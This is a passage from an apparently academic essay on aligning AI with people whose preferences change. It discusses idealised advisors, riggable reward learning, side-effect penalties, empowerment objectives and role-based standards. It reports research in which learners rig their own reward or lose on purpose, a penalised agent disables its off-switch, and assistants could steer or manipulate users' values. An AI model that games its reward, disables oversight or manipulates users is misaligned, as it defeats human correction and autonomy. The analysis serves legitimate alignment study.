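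David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single advisor could have the knowledge this requires. To compare Alice's possible lives, the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside. But experiencing one life can change what another is like. An Amish woman who has known no other way of life experiences hers differently from someone who remembers living in many other ways. The advisor could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end, but would then have to compare judgments made from many different points of view. Sobel also worried that such a superior advisor might see Alice's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

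Connie Rosati added in 1995 that an advisor who could take in all this information would need abilities and traits that Alice lacks. These traits would affect which facts influenced the advisor, so more information would not make the advisor neutral. Alice could also reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so unlike her should decide what is good for her.

A more cautious approach would improve Alice in small steps, with each version of her approving the next. She might first get a good night's sleep, then learn some nutrition, and then spend a month thinking about her health. This avoids handing authority to a stranger all at once, but the result could depend on the order of the steps. Carlsmith argues that someone who learns the same facts, reads the same books and has the same experiences in a different order might end up with different values.

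Full information would remove the effect of order if reflection worked like a Pólya urn, where only the number of draws of each colour matters. But suppose Alice hears six arguments, three for living in a city and three for living in a village, and makes up her mind permanently when two in a row support the same side. Counting only which side each argument supports, there are 20 possible orders. Nine lead her to the city, nine to the village, and two leave her undecided, although she hears the same six arguments every time.

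Even an ideal reasoner who heard every argument before deciding would need a rule for weighing them. In science we can favour rules that have led to true conclusions, but Carlsmith points out that this test is unavailable to someone who thinks a conclusion is correct because the ideal procedure produces it. Alice might use her present views to choose a procedure, but she may be torn between several or wrong about which one to trust. Asking which procedure her ideal self would choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Bad procedures could also pass this test, since a brainwashed person may well endorse brainwashing.

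Carlsmith concludes that we can consult our possible ideal selves as advisors, but we still have to decide which of them to listen to. This weakens the case that an AI system could simply discover our coherent extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues likewise class coherent extrapolated volition as an objective that requires a normative choice. Following it could still be a reasonable policy if people chose the procedure openly and for stated reasons.

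### Agreement across paths

If every reasonable path led to the same preference, nobody would have to choose between paths. Carroll and colleagues formalize a similar idea, calling a decision problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. When some policy is optimal under all of them, it is a natural target even though the person can change. Bob's case is ambiguous because his usual self wants the system never to push, while his converted self wants it always to push.

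A person's possible ideal selves would probably agree on some questions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to spend their resources on eating bricks. An AI system that avoided everything these selves would reject could prevent some terrible mistakes. But this would give it little help with ordinary decisions, such as whether Alice should take a demanding job or spend more time with her family.

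The amount of agreement also depends on how many paths we consider. Suppose that each question has a majority answer and each path independently has a 90 per cent chance of leading to it. Ten paths would agree unanimously on about 35 per cent of such questions, and fifty paths on about 0.5 per cent. Requiring only an 80 per cent majority would cover far more questions, but someone would have to choose that threshold. Someone would also have to decide which paths to include, since a few that involved brainwashing could prevent unanimity on almost anything.

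Agreement between paths also means little if the AI system produced it. Without interference, half of all Pólya urns settle on a majority of red balls, which stand for quiet evenings. If an app adds eight red balls to every urn at the start, 99.8 per cent do. The paths now agree almost completely, but only because of the app, so their agreement is no evidence that quiet evenings are better for people.

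### Starting from the actual person

In his exchange with Wei Dai, Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today. On this view, the assistant should try to learn Alice's current preferences and has no obligation to satisfy those she would have had in other lives. This answers the sceptic well, because today's Alice exists whether or not the assistant learns anything about her, and the assistant can be wrong about what she wants.

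The answer is less complete for an assistant that will work for Alice over many years, because tomorrow's Alice will be just as actual as today's. Serving only her first preferences would bring back the problems of initial reward, and updating them every day would bring back those of real-time reward. The assistant also cannot learn from her choices how long it should act on each preference.

Alice might settle this herself, because people have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew describes a man, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang expects that time with a light-hearted friend would change him that way. An assistant that encouraged the friendship would influence him, but in a direction he already wants. When Alice asks to be refused unhealthy food, she expresses a similar wish about which of her desires should prevail.

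Pettigrew objects that always deferring to such higher-order preferences would give them a veto over everything else a person wants, and Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority just because it is about other desires. Higher-order preferences can also be path-dependent. Alice's wish to want less junk food might come from concern for her health, or from years of advertisements that made her ashamed of her body. Her higher-order preferences may also vary with the question. She might say yes if asked whether she wants help with her diet, and no if asked whether she wants a machine to overrule her. Asking more questions would give the assistant a fuller picture of the conflict but would not settle how to resolve it.

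Another approach is to judge a preference by how it came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Elsewhere Ammann illustrates the distinction with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Unlike Elsa, Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any time.

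Ammann offers this self-direction as a starting point for judging legitimacy, and it explains much of what seems wrong with Elsa's case. It is less decisive in a third case, in which a recommender keeps showing a viewer, Finley, jazz videos until Finley becomes obsessed with jazz. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley had not set out to acquire the taste, and the company profited from the extra viewing. A change can also be legitimate even if the person can't turn back. Parents can't undo having a child, yet most people see nothing illegitimate in coming to love one.

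Even to choose a training method, developers would need to judge whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people with unstable moral preferences, suggests weighting old and new answers differently when a change is legitimate, and using noise-tolerant methods when answers vary at random. If someone's later answers reflect more careful thought, they should probably count for more. But developers could not tell from the answers alone whether careful thought, boredom or manipulation had caused the change.

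Kanwal and Tran propose several standards for how an AI system changes people's preferences. The changes should be coherent, rest on good information, and be ones people endorse on reflection. The system should also not manipulate people, and should leave them more able to direct their own lives. These standards would rule out the cult's influence, but they can conflict with each other. A vivid, accurate film about factory farming might inform people while putting strong emotional pressure on them.

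To apply any such standard to Elsa, developers would need a record of how the cult treated her, not just her listening history. Even with a complete record, someone would have to decide how much pressure is too much, and the answer might depend on whether the pressure came from a parent, a teacher or a company selling subscriptions.

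## Approaches that do not depend on a single stable set of preferences

Developers may never agree on how much pressure is too much, or on which of a person's possible preferences should count. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that depend less on answering these questions. They try to stop the system from steering what it learns, protect people's options, hold the system to agreed standards of conduct, or keep its tasks so limited and easy to correct that future preferences matter little.

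The following case is difficult for all of these designs. Suppose Alice is undecided between having children and joining a religious order. Either choice would be permanent and would change her values. Afterwards, she would rate the life she chose at 10, the other at 2 and never having decided at 0. While undecided, she also thinks that never deciding would be the worst outcome. Her assistant finds her things to read and people to meet, so it could tip her either way. If she would otherwise never decide, guiding her towards either life is unambiguously desirable in the sense described earlier, so this criterion cannot determine which life the assistant should guide her towards.

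### Learning that the system cannot steer

A system that pursues a goal while still learning what the goal is may have a reason to learn one that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to follow and adopts the answer. The banker reward function gives 10 points for becoming a banker, while the doctor reward function gives only 1 point for becoming a doctor.

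Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask, which makes the learning process riggable. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses a point under either reward function, because 9 points are better than 1.

Now suppose that the parents would give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which. Asking either parent reveals a fact that the child cannot change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the parents' answers are instead like two independent coin tosses, asking either gives a 50 per cent chance of "banker". The child cannot change the expected result, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent determines the child's goal.

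In symbols, let h be a complete record of what the system did and observed, R a reward function, π a policy and μ a possible way for the world to be. The two properties are:

unriggable: Σ_h P(h | π) × E[R | h] is the same for every π, from any point onwards

uninfluenceable: P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

In an uninfluenceable learning process, facts about the world determine the probability of each reward function, and the record matters only as evidence about those facts.

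Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the reward for losing. Each reward function still has a 50 per cent chance of being selected, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

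Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards and the same best policy, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The chess agent has such a counterpart too, so the formal guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Designers still have to check that the reward depends on sensible facts.

The proposed remedy is to learn from what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Developers could, for example, tell a system to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the system on. The system could forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what the real note would have said. The researchers tested this in a small simulated grid where both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided asking them and took the banker's reward,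 which earned it −0.1 by the doctor's standard, while the counterfactual learner earned 0.9.

For Alice, this method resembles the natural shifts reward described earlier. It assumes that there is a fact about what she would have come to want without the assistant, and that the assistant can estimate it. Suppose that, depending on chance events, she would have had a 60 per cent chance of having children and a 40 per cent chance of joining the order. The expected rating is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 for children and 5.2 for the order, so the assistant always guides her towards children. This turns a 60 per cent chance into near certainty, even though the assistant has not steered its own learning. Comparing the expected ratings also makes sense only if both of her possible selves use the same scale.

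### Penalties for closing off options

Other researchers try to avoid relying on any estimate of what people want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise a system for changing how well it could pursue other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation. The system still has a main task with reward R, but it maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

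Here Q_i(s, a) is how much the system could still earn from goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two other goals, each worth 10 points if the system does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner reduces the value of one to 4, so the penalty is (6/20)λ, or 0.3λ.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a system that disables its off-switch can score higher on almost every goal. In the experiments, a version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. The full method passed all five tests in small grid worlds, but it needed an accurate model of its surroundings to pass the off-switch test. An ordinary learner passed two of the five. Randomly generated goals were enough for the penalty to work, because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many.

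*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which an agent can easily destroy fragile patterns of living cells, this time using a single auxiliary goal unrelated to the task.

| Task | Reward compared with an ordinary agent | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
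| Building patterns among more fragile cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |

With a much stronger penalty, the agent stopped moving. An assistant with that problem would never help Alice decide. A weaker penalty might not protect her, because it preserves the system's ability to pursue goals, which is only a rough proxy for Alice's ability to pursue her own.

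### Assistance that increases what people can do

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's control over their surroundings, known as empowerment. Researchers usually measure empowerment by how much a person's action reveals about what happens next. If Alice is equally likely to press either of two buttons that open different doors, her choice carries one bit of information about where she will end up, but it carries none if both buttons open the same door.

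*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tested this approach in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. With a simulated human partner in a cramped kitchen, an empowering assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for one that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the partner's reward function. It also scored highest in the other two kitchens, but by smaller margins.

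The paper proves that empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward people achieve if their possible goals are spread evenly and they could eventually reach any state. It calls the second condition ergodicity, but the condition concerns which states people can reach, not whether time averages and ensemble averages agree. Alice doesn't meet it, because she could reach either life while undecided but couldn't move from one to the other.

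A later version trains language models to help programmers. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that completes only the predictable part of what a programmer would write next and stops at the first real decision. If the threshold is a joint probability of 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the assistant suggests three words, because the first three have a joint probability of 0.73 and all four only 0.07. In a study of 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative, and they accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. In tests where a language model simulated the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was almost three times that of a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be useful without inferring someone's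 goals, but it may not apply where mistakes are harder to undo than a bad code suggestion, which a programmer can delete in seconds.

The most developed successor, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is so far a theory without experiments. It measures a person's power by the number of goals they could reliably attain:

power = log₂ Σ_g C_g²,

where C_g is the probability that the person attains goal g if they pursue it, reduced for delay. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but the paper favours 2.) Two certain goals give 1 bit of power, whereas four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give 0 bits. The system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them, but it does not need to know which goals a person has.

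Suppose Alice has three possible goals, which are having children, joining the order and staying uncommitted, and she could attain any of them with certainty. Ignoring delay, her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Once she commits to either life, she can attain only one of the three, and her power falls to 0. An assistant rewarded for her power over many years therefore has an incentive to keep her undecided, although she and both of her possible later selves consider that the worst outcome. The 2024 paper acknowledges this problem, noting that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but that people would not want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

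The newer measure gives Alice some protection. If the assistant refused to help and she couldn't manage alone, both lives would be out of reach and her power would already be 0. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a system to ask for confirmation before an irreversible step but eventually obey. In their example, each command or confirmation has a 10 per cent chance of being a mistake, and the best rule is to ask for one confirmation. If the person starts again whenever the command and confirmation differ, the chance of carrying out an unintended choice falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But this calculation assumes the system considers only the person's present power. A system that also counted her power in later years would have a reason to delay.

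A measure that ignores Alice's actual goals can also favour one life over the other. If the designer's list had eight goals she could attain as a parent and two she could attain in the order, she would have 3 bits of power as a parent and 1 bit in the order. The assistant would tend to guide her towards having children because of how the designer divided up the list. Heitzig and Potham also warn that a system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if this helped them attain more goals.

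Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found that an assistant serving one user took power away from a bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of their simulated environments, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. If Alice has a partner who hopes to raise children with her, an assistant that made it easier for her to join the order could reduce her partner's options.

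### Standards for an assistant's role

An assistant could instead follow rules about how to treat someone who is making such a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles, as drivers follow the rules of the road, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Developers would train a system on human judgments of whether it had met the standards, and the system would learn each user's preferences separately. RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it.

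Their sketch of a good assistant applies fairly directly to Alice's case. Such an assistant recognises that some choices are hard, does not pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed decision. It also leaves room for the person's values to change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them. Alice's assistant would describe both lives accurately, explain that she could not go back after choosing either, and leave the decision to her. This approach seems more useful than a measure of options because it does not discourage commitment or require a forecast of what she will want.

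The standard rests on the plausible assumption that people can agree on good conduct more easily than on what is good for Alice. But the assistant still has to choose which argument to show her first, and the order may affect what she decides. Randomising the order would stop the assistant from favouring one life over another, but how Alice spends the rest of her life might then depend on chance.

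*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that systems also need a richer record of what people care about than a list of preferences, which doesn't show whether someone puts work before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Its proposed "thick models of value" would record the reasons behind a value and how it relates to other values, and would exclude addictions and passing fads.

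One such method, moral graph elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when deciding how to respond, rather than which side they take. People tend to name things like kindness or support, not political slogans.

Thick models also offer a way to distinguish growth in a person's values from drift. A new value may count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the listener.

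This could help an assistant recognise that a cult had pressured someone into new values, but it wouldn't settle Alice's choice. As a mother, she might say she had overlooked how much caring for a child matters, and as a member of the order, she might say the same about prayer. Both accounts describe an omission she has corrected, and both could be sincere. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

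### Whether agreed standards depend on the path

The standards that people agree on can be path-dependent too. Suppose 100 people vote each year on whether assistants may encourage users towards lifelong commitments, and nine more people support either rule after living under it for a year. If 51 people vote in favour the first year, 60 will the next year, but if 49 do, only 40 will. Two people's votes in the first year could therefore determine the rule for decades. AI systems could strengthen this effect, because assistants that follow a rule also influence what people think of it.

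Where people have not reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would agree on in a hypothetical negotiation. This raises the difficulties of idealised preferences again, since the result may depend on how we imagine the negotiation.

Path dependence is less of a problem for standards than for claims about someone's true preferences. A country may drive on the left because of its history, but the rule works as long as everyone follows it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a standard gets its authority from fair agreement, so it doesn't have to be the one that every history would have produced. But the agreement is less fair if AI assistants have already shaped the voters' opinions, or if the people it will burden had no say. This is a good reason to let people reconsider standards regularly, and to forbid assistants from campaigning for the rules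 that govern them.

### Limited tasks, renewed consent and correction

Developers can also give a system less to predict. The system could carry out one limited task, then stop and ask again before continuing, and the person could still undo what it did. As in narrow value learning, preferences would then need to stay the same only until the task is done.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a design that would suit this approach. The system would rank all the options within a task but have no preferences between tasks. It would try to plan a good trip when Alice asked for one, but have no reason to make her want trips more often. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

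This approach assumes that people notice mistakes, are in a position to correct them, and give consent that reflects more than the system's influence. The off-switch experiments show that a suitable penalty can make a simple system accept correction, but there is less reason to trust people's confirmations. Wu's swapped answers suggest that someone asked "Is this still what you want?" might well agree to a plan they had never chosen. The calculation that favoured a single confirmation also assumed that mistakes were independent. If the system has misled Alice, her command and her confirmation will probably contain the same mistake.

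Renewed consent is weakest when the system's influence builds up slowly. Suppose Alice starts five steps away from either commitment and moves one step towards one of them each month. If both directions are equally likely, she has a 50 per cent chance of joining the order. If the assistant's choice of reading raises the chance of a step towards the order from 50 to 60 per cent, her chance of joining rises to 88 per cent.

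Each task in that process might be small, such as finding a book or arranging a visit, and Alice might approve every one. By the later months, however, the assistant would have helped to shape the person giving consent. Her record would not reveal the problem either, because she would reach a commitment after about 19 steps on average, too few to distinguish a 60 per cent chance from an even one.

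It is also hard to make a learning process both easy to correct and impossible for the system to steer. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", because the system can gain by influencing the people who modify it. But a process fixed in advance has to be right the first time. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but still easy to modify. Keeping tasks short may help, because the system then has less to gain from influencing its users.

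Alice could reduce the risk by setting limits before the assistant starts, such as telling it never to recommend either life. This would let her undecided self bind her later selves on how the assistant behaves, but not on which life she chooses. She could also talk to people who don't use the assistant, and stop using it herself for several months before committing. Most of the effect of AI persuasion on opinions fades within months, so a break might weaken the influence of the assistant's arguments, but it might do little about friendships or habits the assistant had helped her form. She needs to take these precautions before taking her vows or having a child, because she can't undo either decision afterwards, even though she can still correct the assistant.
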